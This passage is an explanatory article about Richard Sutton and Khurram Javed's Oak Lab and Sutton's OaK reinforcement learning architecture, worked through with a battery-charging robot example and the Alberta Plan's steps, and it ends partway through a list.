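# Oak Lab's research agenda and Sutton's OaK architecture

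## Who founded Oak Lab, and the terms needed to follow its plans

Oak Lab is a small artificial intelligence company that Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed founded in July 2026. They want to build agents that keep learning for as long as they run. An agent is a system that repeatedly receives observations and a reward and chooses actions. Their plan is based on OaK (Options and Knowledge), an agent design that Sutton has presented in talks since 2025. Nobody has yet shown a large-scale version of it.

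### The founders and the company

Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. He and Andrew Barto wrote the field's standard textbook and shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He moved to the University of Alberta in Edmonton in 2003, started its reinforcement learning laboratory, and from 2017 led an Edmonton lab for DeepMind, Google's AI subsidiary. DeepMind closed that lab in January 2023. The Logic's *AI pioneer eyes new Alberta-based venture after parting ways with Google's DeepMind* (2023) reported that Sutton then left Google and spoke of running a small independent research body. In June 2023 he announced Openmind, a non-profit. According to Golob's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton announces new venture Open Mind Research* (2023), its program was the Alberta Plan,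 a 12-step research plan that Sutton had published in 2022 with his colleagues Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski.

In September 2023 he also joined Keen Technologies, a Dallas-based company working on artificial general intelligence. John Carmack, the programmer behind the games Doom and Quake, had founded it a year earlier. Keen had five people, according to The Logic's *AI pioneer Sutton partners with ex-Meta executive's startup*. It had raised $20 million in a first round from backers including the venture firm Sequoia Capital. The two men aimed for "a genuine AI prototype by 2030", according to *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). Sutton is Amii's chief scientific advisor, and he kept that post and his university one while at Keen.

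Javed is a former student of Sutton's. His CV, from around 2023, lists a software engineering degree in Islamabad, a master's at Alberta under Martha White, and a doctorate under Sutton that began in September 2021. His research in those years was close to what the company works on now. In a 2019 paper, he and White trained networks to form internal representations that later learning would damage less. In a 2023 paper, he, Sutton and others found a way for a network with memory to learn at every moment, instead of in batches, with little computation. The doctorate grew out of a joint project, and the two had worked together for about six months before Javed applied, he said on Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast episode that is the fullest public account of the company so far.

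Both men announced on 13 July 2026 that they were leaving Keen. The break looks friendly. Sutton's post praised Carmack and described the new company as "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence". In the rest of the post, which BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes, Sutton wrote that Oak Lab, like Keen, believes in reinforcement learning and in intelligence that comes from run-time experience. He added that current deep learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need new ideas rather than tweaks. So the disagreement seems to be about the learning algorithms inside the agent, and much less about the agent's purpose.

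Oak Lab's location is unclear. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* puts it in Toronto but lists only Sutton's post on X as a source. BetaKit includes the story in its coverage of the Prairies, which include Alberta, and Taproot Edmonton's *Tech Roundup* (2026) ran it among Edmonton's technology headlines, but neither gives a city for the company. Sutton's other positions are in Edmonton, so Alberta is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess.

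Javed told Sequoia's hosts that the founders were hiring, that they already had most of the first team in mind, and that they would grow slowly to "maybe a handful or two or three". No funding announcement had appeared by the start of December 2026. Sutton told the same hosts, "I talked to you guys about investing today", but that doesn't establish that they agreed on a deal. An unrelated Israeli company called Oak, which manages digital identities, raised $60 million in the week Oak Lab was founded (Dina, 2026, *Oak raises $60M for an AI-native identity platform*).

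### A robot that must keep its battery charged

Most of the terms Sutton and Javed use come from reinforcement learning. Nearly all of them can be explained with the example of a robot that cleans the floors of an office building and has to return to a charging dock before its battery runs out.

The robot is the agent, and everything outside its control program is the environment, including the floor, the people who walk past and its own battery. Every ten minutes, say, it receives an observation (a camera image, a battery reading) and picks an action, such as cleaning on or heading for the dock. It also receives a reward, which is a single number. The reward might be +1 for ten minutes of cleaning, 0 for ten minutes of driving or charging, and −20 if the battery goes flat and somebody has to carry the robot back. Nobody gives the robot instructions about docks. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*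 (2022) describes the whole aim of an intelligent agent as coming "to predict and control" its input signals, above all the reward.

A policy is a rule that sets how likely each action is in each situation. An early policy might be to clean nine times out of ten, regardless of the battery reading. The robot would then receive a steady reward of +1 for a while, followed by −20. To do better, it has to look past the next reward, because over the next ten minutes cleaning always brings a higher reward than driving.

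The value function does this. It is a learned estimate of the reward still to come from a situation. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount of 0.9, the next reward counts in full, the one after it is multiplied by 0.9, the third by 0.81, and so on. If each reward is 1, a situation in which the robot could clean forever without a break is worth 10. A situation with a low battery far from the dock is worth much less, even though the robot hasn't lost any reward yet.

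The robot can't store a separate value for every camera image it might ever see. It describes its situation with features instead, which are numbers that it computes from its experience. Let there be three:

- the battery charge, from 0 to 1
- whether the dock is in view (1 if so, 0 if not)
- whether a faulty corridor light is flickering (1 or 0)

The third has nothing to do with batteries or cleaning, and it is there on purpose.

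Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts, and the estimated value is the sum of each feature times its weight. A neural network does this with many layers of weights. Early layers turn raw pixels into features, later layers turn those into more complicated features, and the last layer adds them up into an estimate. A network therefore learns its features as well as how much each one counts. Engineers also call weights parameters, and Oak Lab's stated long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts.

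### One learning update, with numbers

Say the weights are 8 for charge, 2 for the dock and 0 for the light. The robot's battery is half charged, it can see the dock, and the light is flickering. It estimates the value as 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 6.

The robot drives to the dock and charges for the rest of the ten minutes, receiving a reward of 0. The battery is now at 0.75 and the dock is still in view, so the same weights give a value of 8 × 0.75 + 2 = 8. The robot can now make a better estimate of the earlier situation's value by adding the reward it received to the discounted value of the new situation, which gives 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Its original estimate was 6, so the error is 1.2.

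This way of learning an estimate from a later estimate is called temporal-difference learning, and it is one of the contributions Sutton is best known for. It matters for an agent that learns as it goes, because the robot can correct its estimates after every step instead of waiting until the end of the day to find out how things went.

The correction itself is ordinary gradient descent. Each weight moves in the direction that reduces the error, in proportion to how strongly it influenced the estimate. In a simple sum like this one, the influence of a weight is just the value of its feature, so the rule is:

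change in weight = step size × error × feature value

The step size determines how much the weights change in response to an error. With a step size of 0.1, the update is as follows.

| Feature | Feature value | Weight before | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery charge | 0.5 | 8 | +0.06 | 8.06 |
| Dock in view | 1 | 2 | +0.12 | 2.12 |
| Light flickering | 1 | 0 | +0.12 | 0.12 |

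The new estimate for the same situation is 8.06 × 0.5 + 2.12 + 0.12 = 6.27, a little closer to 7.2. A step size of 1 would have moved it to 8.7, well past the target, which is why people keep step sizes small. The arithmetic is the same in a neural network, except that a procedure called backpropagation has to calculate how much each weight in the earlier layers influenced the estimate. When the method learns from one example or a small batch at a time, it is usually called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD.

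In the last row, the flickering light has gained exactly as much weight as the dock, because both features had the value 1 when the error occurred. Under this rule, a feature's past usefulness has no effect on the update. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* summarizes the complaint in the lab's first research post, which is that SGD spreads the blame for every error across all its parameters and so absorbs noise along with the pattern. ("All" is a slight exaggeration, since the weight of a feature with the value 0 would not have changed in the example.) Because the flicker predicts nothing, the light's weight will drift around zero over many days without settling, and each wobble makes the robot's estimates a bit worse. This hardly matters with three features, but it is a more serious problem for an agent with millions of features, most of them irrelevant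 at any given time.

A smaller step size for every weight would make the light's weight fluctuate less, but it would slow down the dock's weight by the same factor. Sutton proposes giving each weight its own step size and having the agent learn the step sizes too. If the light's step size were 0.001 and the dock's stayed at 0.1, the same error would move the light's weight by 0.0012 and the dock's by 0.12. The hard part is getting the agent to discover on its own which features should have small step sizes and which should have large ones.

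### Models and planning

So far the robot learns only from what it actually does, so it has to run out of battery to learn what happens when it does. A model lets it learn some of this in advance. A model is a learned prediction of which situation an action will lead to and how much reward the robot will collect on the way. Planning means using the model, instead of new experience, to improve the policy or the value function.

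Suppose the battery is at 0.3 and the dock is out of view. The model predicts that ten more minutes of cleaning would bring a reward of 1 and leave the charge at 0.15, with the dock still out of view. Using the round weights from before the update, that situation is worth 8 × 0.15 = 1.2, so continuing to clean is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1.2 = 2.08. Driving would bring no reward but would leave the robot in view of the dock with a charge of 0.25. That situation is worth 8 × 0.25 + 2 = 4, so driving is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. Because driving has the higher value, the robot turns around, without first having to run flat in that corridor.

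In chess or Go, the rules of the game supply the model. An office building has no such rules, so the robot has to learn what its actions do, a difference Sutton emphasizes on the Sequoia podcast. A learned model can be wrong, for example if somebody has closed a door between the robot and the dock. Javed argues that the agent should learn its own model rather than use a simulator built by engineers, because the agent can correct its model as soon as a prediction fails, while a hand-built simulator stays wrong until a person notices.

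### Design time and run time

Design time is when people build and train the agent, and run time is when it acts in its world. The same learning update can happen in either. A robot's manufacturer could run the update a billion times in a test building and freeze the weights before shipping, or it could leave the update switched on after shipping so that the robot keeps learning.

The two robots may behave identically on the first day. Then the battery ages, until half a charge lasts fifteen minutes instead of a little over thirty. The weight of 8 on battery charge is now far too high. A robot with fixed weights will keep valuing half a charge as if the battery were new, so it will repeatedly run out of power in the same corridor. The robot that still learns gets a large negative error the first time this happens and lowers the weight. Sutton and Javed expect the world to hold far more such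 changes and surprises than any designer could cover beforehand, so they put learning at run time at the center of their program.

Today's language models mostly resemble the first robot. Their developers train them at enormous expense, often with reinforcement learning in the later stages, and then release them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that a frontier model's weights stay fixed after release. When Anthropic's model Claude appears to remember a user, it is reading separately stored notes from earlier chats.

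Sequoia's Sonya Huang objected, telling the founders that the models do form memories of their users and pick things up within a conversation. Sutton replied that "their weights never change". Javed agreed that the weights stay the same, but said that new context changes the model's state and that the model has learned during training how to use it. For the robot, this would be like a note that its battery ran flat twice yesterday, which helps if the robot learned during training how to use such notes. Javed is happy for developers to do as much training as they like before release, provided the model keeps learning afterwards.

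He also allowed an exception. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates the weights of its autocomplete model from what its users do. As Javed understands it, Cursor makes each update from the pooled data of thousands or millions of people, so no single user can teach their own copy anything in particular. The model does learn after release, but not in the way a robot would if it adjusted itself after every ten minutes in its own corridor. Design time and run time are therefore less distinct in practice than Sutton's remark suggests, and a fair test of his view has to measure how much a system can do with fixed weights and good notes.

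### OaK in three sentences

OaK is a design for a reinforcement learning agent that learns a model of its world and plans with it. According to *The Oak Architecture*, NeurIPS's abstract of a talk by Sutton, every component keeps learning at run time. Each learned weight has its own step size, which the agent adjusts from experience. The agent also keeps building more abstract knowledge by repeating these steps: it constructs a feature, sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about, learns an option (a policy with a rule for when to stop) for doing so, learns a model of where the option leads, and plans with that model.

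## The OaK architecture, process by process

Sutton presented OaK at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in Edmonton in August 2025, at the machine learning conference NeurIPS that December, and in a lecture at MIT in May 2026. The idea appeared earlier in his 2020 workshop talk, *The FOAK Cycle for Model-based Life-long Learning*, which described an endless cycle of features, options and knowledge, and in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, where step 11 is an agent called Oak. Two papers he wrote with colleagues, in 1999 and 2022, give the exact definitions of options and their models.

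### Three design goals

Sutton wants the agent to be domain-general, experiential and open-ended.

A domain-general design contains nothing about any particular world. Under this rule, an engineer could give the cleaning robot a procedure for inventing its own features but could not program it to recognize charging docks. The rule follows from *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay in which Sutton argued that building human knowledge into AI systems helps at first but later holds them back, because methods that improve with more computation overtake them. At MIT he imagined a core architecture of "something like five pages of code", according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Some critics, however, think OaK already builds in too much structure.

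An experiential agent gets its knowledge from what happens to it at run time, without a special training phase. The Alberta Plan has a strict version of this called temporal uniformity. If the agent learns, plans or invents subtasks at all, it does so on every time step. This leaves less room for training before release than Javed would allow, though The Alberta Plan acknowledges that departing from the rule may sometimes be better.

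The third principle is that the agent should be open-ended, meaning that only computing power limits how sophisticated its concepts can become. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* lists the reward hypothesis as the third principle instead, but that hypothesis is an assumption about what goals are rather than something the agent should achieve.

### The reward hypothesis

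Sutton hypothesizes that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number the agent receives, the reward. If this is true, a designer can tell an OaK agent what to do through the reward alone, and every subtask the agent sets itself is ultimately a means to that reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what someone has to assume for this to hold. They start from preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. They prove that a reward can represent these preferences if and only if five conditions are met. Four are the standard axioms of rational choice from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

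- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into both gambles, with the same probability, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four already give every history a utility, but to turn that utility into a reward the agent might have to remember everything that ever happened to it. The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, makes the latest observation and action sufficient. Write t for that latest observation and action, and h for the history that follows. The condition then gives

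u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where u is the utility, r(t) is the reward and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1, which may differ from one t to another.

Goals that break the fifth condition are easy to find. Suppose the robot's owner wants corridors A and B each cleaned once, and a second cleaning of the same corridor is worth nothing. At the start, cleaning A and cleaning B are equally good, but after the robot has cleaned A, cleaning B is better than cleaning A again. The formula allows the earlier action to shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't turn a difference of zero into a positive one. So no reward of this kind expresses the goal unless the robot can also observe which corridors are already clean. In practice, a designer can often fix this type of failure by letting the agent observe more.

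Completeness is harder to repair. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), encoding a goal as a reward rules out goals that are incomparable or have no common measure. An owner who doesn't know how many minutes of cleaning would make up for frightening a visitor must still choose a number. OaK's designers therefore accept the reward hypothesis as a restriction in return for a simple agent, though the restriction is mild for floor cleaning.

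### From a simple learner to OaK

In the August 2025 talk, Sutton built up to OaK through a series of simpler agents. The simplest learns a policy and a value function using a description of its situation that somebody else supplies. A better agent constructs its own description by keeping a running summary of what it has seen, because a robot, for example, may not be able to tell which floor it is on from one camera image. The next agent also learns a model of the world, which Sutton calls a transition model, and plans with it. OaK adds problems that the agent sets for itself, each about attaining one feature.

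Without the self-posed problems, this architecture is close to what the Alberta Plan calls the base agent. Its perception component turns each observation into an updated description of the situation, which the policies, value functions and transition model all use. Perception, policies and value functions must finish within every time step so that the robot can always react. Planning runs in the background with the remaining computation, and working out one plan may take many time steps. The Alberta Plan compares this to a chess player who doesn't make a move until she is sure of it. The policy can choose a harmless action while planning works out a better one.

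### Eight processes that run at once

OaK consists of eight processes, all running in parallel, and each uses the output of some of the others.

| Process | What goes in | What comes out | What uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn the main policy and value function | Features, reward | Actions, value estimates, a weight for each feature | Ranking, subtasks, planning |
| Generate features | Existing features | Candidate features | All the learning processes, ranking |
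| Rank features | Weights, records of usefulness | An ordered list of features | Subtasks, models, removal of features |
| Pose subtasks | High-ranked features, reward, main value function | One subtask per feature | Option learning |
| Learn options | Subtasks, experience | A policy, a stopping rule and a value function for each subtask | Model learning, action |
| Learn option models | Options, experience | Predicted reward and end situation | Planning |
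| Plan | Models, value function | A better policy and value function | Action, records |
| Keep records | The use made of every element | An estimate of each element's usefulness | Ranking, removal of elements |

The main value function learns by temporal-difference updates, as the floor-cleaning robot's did. The temporal-difference error also adjusts the policy, making an action more likely if it turned out better than expected.

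New features are combinations of old ones. The robot can multiply "dock in view" by "battery low" to get a feature that is 1 only when both hold. It could also use older signals, such as a fading trace of a dock it saw a minute ago. Sutton told Sequoia Capital's hosts that he doesn't want to rely on gradient descent for this, because it only moves in directions already known to help. He prefers "generate and test", in which the agent proposes many new units with random initial weights and the ordinary learning process then determines which are useful.

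The agent can keep only a limited number of features, so it has to rank them. One obvious way is by their weight in the value function, which should put the flickering light near the bottom. The Alberta Plan also uses the ranking to choose which features the model predicts, so the model can leave out the flicker and be smaller without losing anything. In the plan, the results of model learning and planning can also change the ranking.

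For each feature near the top, the agent sets itself the subtask of reaching a situation where that feature is high. The agent still counts the ordinary reward along the way and adds a bonus for the feature at the end. A robot whose subtask is to reach its charger would therefore avoid a shortcut that damages the robot. At MIT, Sutton illustrated self-posed problems with a video of a baby going from one toy to the next, which he narrated with questions like "Can I get that toy's sound to occur again?"

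### Options and what they lead to

The solution to a subtask is an option. Formally, an option o is a pair (π, β):

- π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a in situation s.
- β(s) is the probability of stopping on arrival in situation s.

The definition comes from *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999), which also included a third element, the set of situations in which the option may start. One of its examples was a mobile robot's procedure for docking with its battery charger. The robot may start the procedure only when the charger is in sight, and it stops when it has docked or lost sight of the charger. Later work on OaK drops the starting set for simplicity.

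An ordinary action is also an option under this definition. Its policy always chooses that action, and the option always stops after one step. The agent can therefore compare "move forward one step" directly with "go to the charger", even though going to the charger takes minutes.

The robot can learn about an option while doing something else, so it doesn't have to practice each option separately. This is called off-policy learning. Suppose the robot is cleaning, and its current policy gives moving forward a probability of 0.3, while the charger option gives it 0.9. If the robot moves forward, the option's learning update is given three times the weight (0.9 ÷ 0.3). If it takes an action the option would never choose, the update is given zero weight. One stretch of cleaning can therefore train many options at once, though large ratios like this make the learning noisier.

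To plan with an option, the agent needs a model of it, and the model has two parts. One predicts the reward that the agent will collect before the option stops:

r(s, o) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, up to the step at which o stops]

Here E means the average over everything that could happen, R₁ is the first reward after starting in s, and γ is the discount. The other part predicts where the option ends:

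p(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ × Pr(o stops after k steps, in situation s′)

The sum runs over all possible durations k. Because of the factor γᵏ, p isn't quite a probability. If an option always reaches the charger after exactly ten steps and γ is 0.9, then p is 0.9¹⁰, about 0.35. The prediction already includes the delay, so planning doesn't require tracking how long each option takes.

A real robot couldn't list every situation it might end up in. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) uses a model that predicts only the average features of those situations. If a closed door stops the robot one time in five, the model predicts 0.8 for "at the charger", which describes no situation the robot will ever be in. The average is enough when the value function is a weighted sum of features, because the value of the average then equals the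 average of the values. This equality isn't guaranteed for other kinds of value function.

These models are the "knowledge" in "Options and Knowledge". At MIT Sutton put it this way: "knowledge is a belief about options."

### The planning update

Planning improves the estimated value V of a situation s by looking ahead with every available option, actions included, and taking the best result:

V(s) ← max over o of [ r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) × V(s′) ]

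The sum runs over all situations s′ in which the option might stop. An agent that works with features can't overwrite a single table entry this way, so it treats the right-hand side as a target and adjusts its weights to bring its estimate closer to that target. It uses the same rule the robot used to learn from real experience, except that the target comes from the model.

The 2022 paper's definition of a useful option follows from this formula. An option is useful if its model gives the maximum in at least one situation, because otherwise the planner would get the same values without it. OaK's record-keeping process collects this kind of evidence for features, subtasks, options and models. Under the Alberta Plan, the agent eventually deletes a model that never makes a difference in planning, along with its option and subtask, and gives the space to a feature that hasn't had a subtask yet.

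### A robot ten steps from its charger

Suppose the robot is ten steps from its charger. Each step gives a reward of -1, being at the charger is worth 50, and there is no discounting. The FC-STOMP sequence then goes as follows.

1. Feature construction: the robot combines "wheels not turning" with "battery charge rising" into a new feature. The feature is 1 only at the charger, although nobody has told the robot what a charger is.
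2. Subtask: the feature ranks high, because good rewards tend to follow it. The robot sets itself the problem of making it 1, at as little cost as possible.
3. Option: through trial and error, the robot learns a policy that drives it to the charger, and a rule to stop there.
4. Model: the robot learns that from its present position the option collects a reward of −10 and ends at the charger.
5. Planning: one update gives −10 + 50 = 40.

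With single-step models, the robot has to compute values backward from the charger. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 0 everywhere except at the charger, and updates every position once per sweep. In the first sweep, only the position next to the charger gets a correct value, −1 + 50 = 49. All the others get −1, the penalty for one step, because the estimates for their neighbors are still 0.

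| Completed sweeps | 1 step away | 5 steps away | 10 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | 49 | 45 | −5 |
| 9 | 49 | 45 | −9 |
| 10 | 49 | 45 | 40 |

For nine sweeps, the estimate ten steps from the charger gets steadily worse, and a robot acting on it during that time would have no reason to head for the charger. If the planner started next to the charger and worked outward, ten single updates would be enough, but it would need a way to choose where to start.

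The same principle applies with discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, the option's predicted reward is about −6.5, the 50 at the end shrinks to about 17.4, and a single update gives their sum, roughly 10.9.

The single update leaves out the learning needed to acquire the option and its model. If the robot needed the charger only once, that learning would be wasted. It is worthwhile when the value of being at the charger keeps changing while the route stays the same. When the battery is nearly full, for example, being there might be worth only 5, and one update with the same model gives −5, so the robot keeps cleaning. In the 2022 paper, Sutton and his co-authors explicitly assume that option models will be accurate and stable while the value function keeps changing.

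The 1999 paper contains a small demonstration of the same effect. Sutton, Precup and Singh used a grid of four rooms connected by hallways, and gave the planner ready-made options for going from anywhere in a room to either of its hallways, along with accurate models of those options. When the goal was in a hallway, planning with ordinary actions extended the area with correct values by one cell per sweep, while planning with the options gave every cell an accurate value after two sweeps. They then moved the goal to the middle of a room, where the hallway options alone could never reach it. With both actions and options available, the values spread cell by cell until they reached a hallway, then room by room, and were close to correct everywhere after four sweeps.

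These conditions were favorable, since the options were sensible and the agent didn't have to discover anything. Sutton and colleagues also warn that adding options can slow planning. The agent must evaluate every option in each situation, and that work is wasted on options that never give the maximum. An agent that invents its own options will produce many bad ones, so OaK depends on its record-keeping to remove them.

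### How one solved subtask leads to the next

So far the robot has one new option. Sutton's claim of open-endedness depends on repeating the sequence with features that the robot couldn't have computed before. In the 2020 talk, he described an agent that forms more abstract features as it solves its problems and plans with the resulting models, then bases new options on those features.

The charger example suggests one way this could happen. The option model predicts how much energy the robot would use to reach the charger from any position. The robot can subtract that amount from the energy left in its battery to get a new number, its safety margin. No sensor measures this margin, and the robot couldn't have calculated it before learning the option model. If the margin proves useful for predicting reward, it can become the basis for a new subtask, perhaps to finish a stretch of cleaning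 with a comfortable margin. The option for that subtask might take an hour and include many decisions about where to clean. Once the robot has a model of this option, it can plan a whole shift as a handful of such stretches.

Option models can also be joined together. If going to the charger costs 10 and going from there to the elevator costs 15, the combined option costs 25 and ends at the elevator. For options that might end in several places, the calculation is

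r(s, o₁ then o₂) = r(s, o₁) + Σ p(s′ | s, o₁) × r(s′, o₂)

*Compositional Planning Using Optimal Option Models* (2012) extends this to many levels. Earlier planning methods built option models from single actions, or used option models to calculate values, but stopped at shallow hierarchies. In the 2012 method, each new model can immediately be used to build others, so the mathematics allows levels of abstraction to stack, at least when someone has supplied the subgoals.

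The Alberta Plan adds a way to combine options at the same time, called an option keyboard. Each subtask is a key, and the agent can play several keys as a chord. A chord can either blend the policies of the individual options or define a new subtask, which is to stop where the sum of the chosen features is highest. For example, if the robot blends "go to the charger" with "go to a quiet place", it may end up halfway between the two, whereas if it treats the pair as a new subtask, it can learn to find a charger in a quiet corridor.

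All this allows the hierarchy to grow, but doesn't guarantee that it will be useful. An agent with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs to combine, even before it considers triples or different ways of combining features. Almost all of those combinations will be useless. More computing power lets the agent try more of them, but whether this leads to better concepts depends on how well the agent chooses which to try and which to keep.

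### What Sutton has not yet specified

The largest gap in the architecture is how to choose new features. In the 2025 talk, Sutton had many ideas for generating them but no specific proposal. The Alberta Plan leaves the main questions open: how to construct a new feature, when to discard an old one to make room, and which one to discard.

Judging a feature is difficult partly because the evidence comes late. The safety margin might do little for the robot's predictions at first, and its benefit might appear only after the robot has posed a subtask for it, learned the option and its model, and planned with the model. An agent that discards features too early will lose the ones that lead to higher levels, but waiting too long will leave it with many useless ones. Rare events pose a similar problem. An option for leaving the building in a fire could look useless for years, and a simple rule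 that deletes unused models would remove its model before the robot needed it.

The Alberta Plan describes perception as perhaps the least understood part of the base agent. Researchers can design summaries of the past by hand, but it is an open question how an agent should learn its own summary in a form that serves all the other processes. The Alberta Plan also says it is unclear how to plan effectively when the model is approximate, the options vary in length and the world is partly random. For instance, the agent needs a rule for choosing which situations to plan from. Existing methods such as prioritized sweeping, which starts with the situations whose estimates are likely to change most, work best in small problems where the agent can list every situation.

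*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) argues that a long-lived agent should also be able to keep several plans going at once, advancing one while another waits. The robot might clean on its way to the charger, or put off a noisy room until a meeting ends. The paper considers options a good starting point, but it says that existing planning methods only partly solve the coordination problem and that the agent would also have to learn its hierarchy instead of receiving it from a designer. The option keyboard addresses some of this, because a chord can combine several aims, but it doesn't give the agent a way to set one plan aside and return to it later.

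Sutton told Sequoia's hosts that the field has no examples of learning a model and then planning with it. Javed narrowed the claim to models with "self-discovered abstractions", since other researchers do learn models that predict the next second or millisecond. At MIT, Sutton said the lack of reliable continual learning was the main reason he couldn't show a large-scale example of OaK.

Even if each of the eight processes learns reliably, they might not stay consistent with one another. If the robot's "at the charger" feature changes slightly because the network that computes it is still learning, its subtask changes too. The option now solves a slightly outdated problem, the model describes an option that is about to change, and the planner uses both. Small changes may be harmless, since each process can catch up, but nobody has shown that this remains true with thousands of features and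 several levels of options. Sutton is aware of the risk. When asked for the company's most ambitious aim, he described a mind that keeps its own knowledge coherent "rather than drifting off into crazy land".

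## What Oak Lab plans to do and which parts of OaK come first

Oak Lab's founders have three main aims. They first want to build neural networks that learn continually, then agents that discover their own abstractions and plan with them, and finally a mind that keeps its own knowledge coherent. Most of the technical detail they have given so far concerns the first aim.

### Three aims, in order

In continual deep learning, a network with many layers keeps learning from each new experience without losing what it knows or its ability to learn more. Sutton told Sequoia Capital's hosts that this "unlocks everything else", because it would let an agent keep its model of the world up to date. OaK needs it because every policy, option and model in the design has to keep changing at run time.

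Sonya Huang, one of the hosts, asked whether this was an unsolved research problem, given that a company can already update a model's weights from what its users do. Javed replied that the gap is "absolutely" algorithmic. Updating a whole network on one example damages much of what it had learned. Pooling examples from many users, as Cursor does, avoids this, but a robot alone in its building has only its own experience to learn from.

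The founders want to solve this with learned step sizes and with generate and test, Sutton's preferred way of finding new features. Most of the learned step sizes end up tiny, so a new example changes only a small part of the network. Continual backpropagation, which Sutton and colleagues published before the company existed, already does a simple version of generate and test. Sutton hopes to combine it with learned step sizes "in the next couple years", which makes this the program's nearest-term goal.

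Javed said many researchers had already worked on learning to learn between 2016 and 2018, but in a more limited setting, with a known range of problems. Oak Lab wants an agent to do it from a single stream of experience. He also doubted that anyone could add these algorithms to a finished language model, because a network has to learn its step sizes along with its knowledge. A developer would have to train a new model from scratch, which would be expensive for a small company.

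The second aim is abstraction. Javed gave the example of elite athletes, who often have their own odd terms for very specific things they do, and sometimes have no term at all. An agent would have to find such units of behavior for itself, and its model would predict what follows from each one. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (胡, 2026) reports that Sutton, speaking in Shanghai six days after announcing the company, said a model should answer questions like "If I take this job, will I be happy?" He called it extremely narrow to treat a world model as a simulator of low-level physics.

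The third aim is for the agent to represent knowledge at every scale, from tiny movements to flying between cities, in the same way and to keep it correct without outside help. Sutton pointed out that people check a language model's knowledge in the last stages of training and then freeze it. An agent that never freezes its knowledge needs some other safeguard, and he described what it should achieve but not how it would work. He expects a single design to produce many minds, because each copy would learn from its own experience.

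Neither founder described a product, but Sutton gave examples of systems that could learn from experience, which were a robot, software that routes data through the internet, and an assistant on a phone.

### The twelve steps of the Alberta Plan

The order of the aims follows *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, which has these steps:

1. Learn continually from examples with known answers, using fixed features.
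2. Find new features in the same setting.
3. Predict signals that unfold over time, including signals other than reward.
4. Choose actions, again learning continually.
5. Make predictions in terms of average reward, without discounting.
6. Act in problems that never end or start over.
7. Plan with average reward as the goal.
8. Build a first prototype that plans with a model of single actions.
9. Control which situations the agent plans from, and how it explores.
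10. Add the STOMP progression (subtask, option, model, planning).
11. Build Oak.
12. Use an agent of this kind to amplify the intelligence of a person or another agent.

Oak is step 11, the second-to-last, and STOMP is step 10. The name STOMP has no "FC" for feature construction yet, because the search for features already begins at step 2. At step 10, an agent can turn its best features into options and plan with them. At step 11, it also judges which of these elements are useful and replaces the rest.

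Sutton told Sequoia's hosts that the second half of the steps is all about getting the abstractions right. That is a loose summary, since steps 7 to 9 are mostly about planning and how to control it, and options first appear at step 10. He also called step 2 "continual deep learning", although its title in the paper is "Supervised feature finding". His description fits, because step 2 is about a multilayer network that must track changing targets. The learned step sizes belong to step 1, so the lab's first aim covers steps 1 and 2.

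In step 1, the learner receives a list of numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on, and has to predict a target:

target = w₁\*x₁ + w₂\*x₂ + … + b\* + noise

The true weights, marked with stars, drift over time, so the learner can never finish. It adjusts each of its own weights by this rule:

change in wᵢ = αᵢ × error × (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Unlike the cleaning robot's rule, this one gives each weight its own step size αᵢ and rescales each feature using running estimates of its mean μᵢ and spread σᵢ. To see why scale matters, suppose the robot's battery sensor reports a percentage, so that half charge is 50 instead of 0.5. With the earlier step size of 0.1 and error of 1.2, the weight on battery charge would change by 6, and the value estimate would jump by 300, compared with 0.03 in the original units. Engineers usually choose units and step sizes by hand to avoid this, and the Alberta Plan's first step is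 meant to make that unnecessary. Sutton and his co-authors wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet firmly established how much rescaling features this way helps.

Sutton starts with known answers because this is the simplest setting in which the problems of continual learning appear. According to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a 'grand scientific prize'*, he describes the plan as a retreat for this reason. However, he told Sequoia's hosts that no animal learns from known answers, because nobody can show it how to twitch its muscles. Success in the first two steps would still leave open whether the methods work for an agent whose own actions change what it sees next, which Steps 3 and 4 have to settle.

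The 2022 plan covered five to ten years, so it runs until sometime between 2027 and 2032. Work on the steps was expected to happen out of order, and Sutton had already co-written a paper on step 10's subtasks. The lab's early focus therefore doesn't mean that nobody has worked on the later steps.

### How much of OaK is ready

In his August 2025 talk, Sutton gave each of OaK's eight processes one of four ratings:

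- It would be done if continual deep learning and meta-learning worked.
- There are many ideas for it, but no specific proposal.
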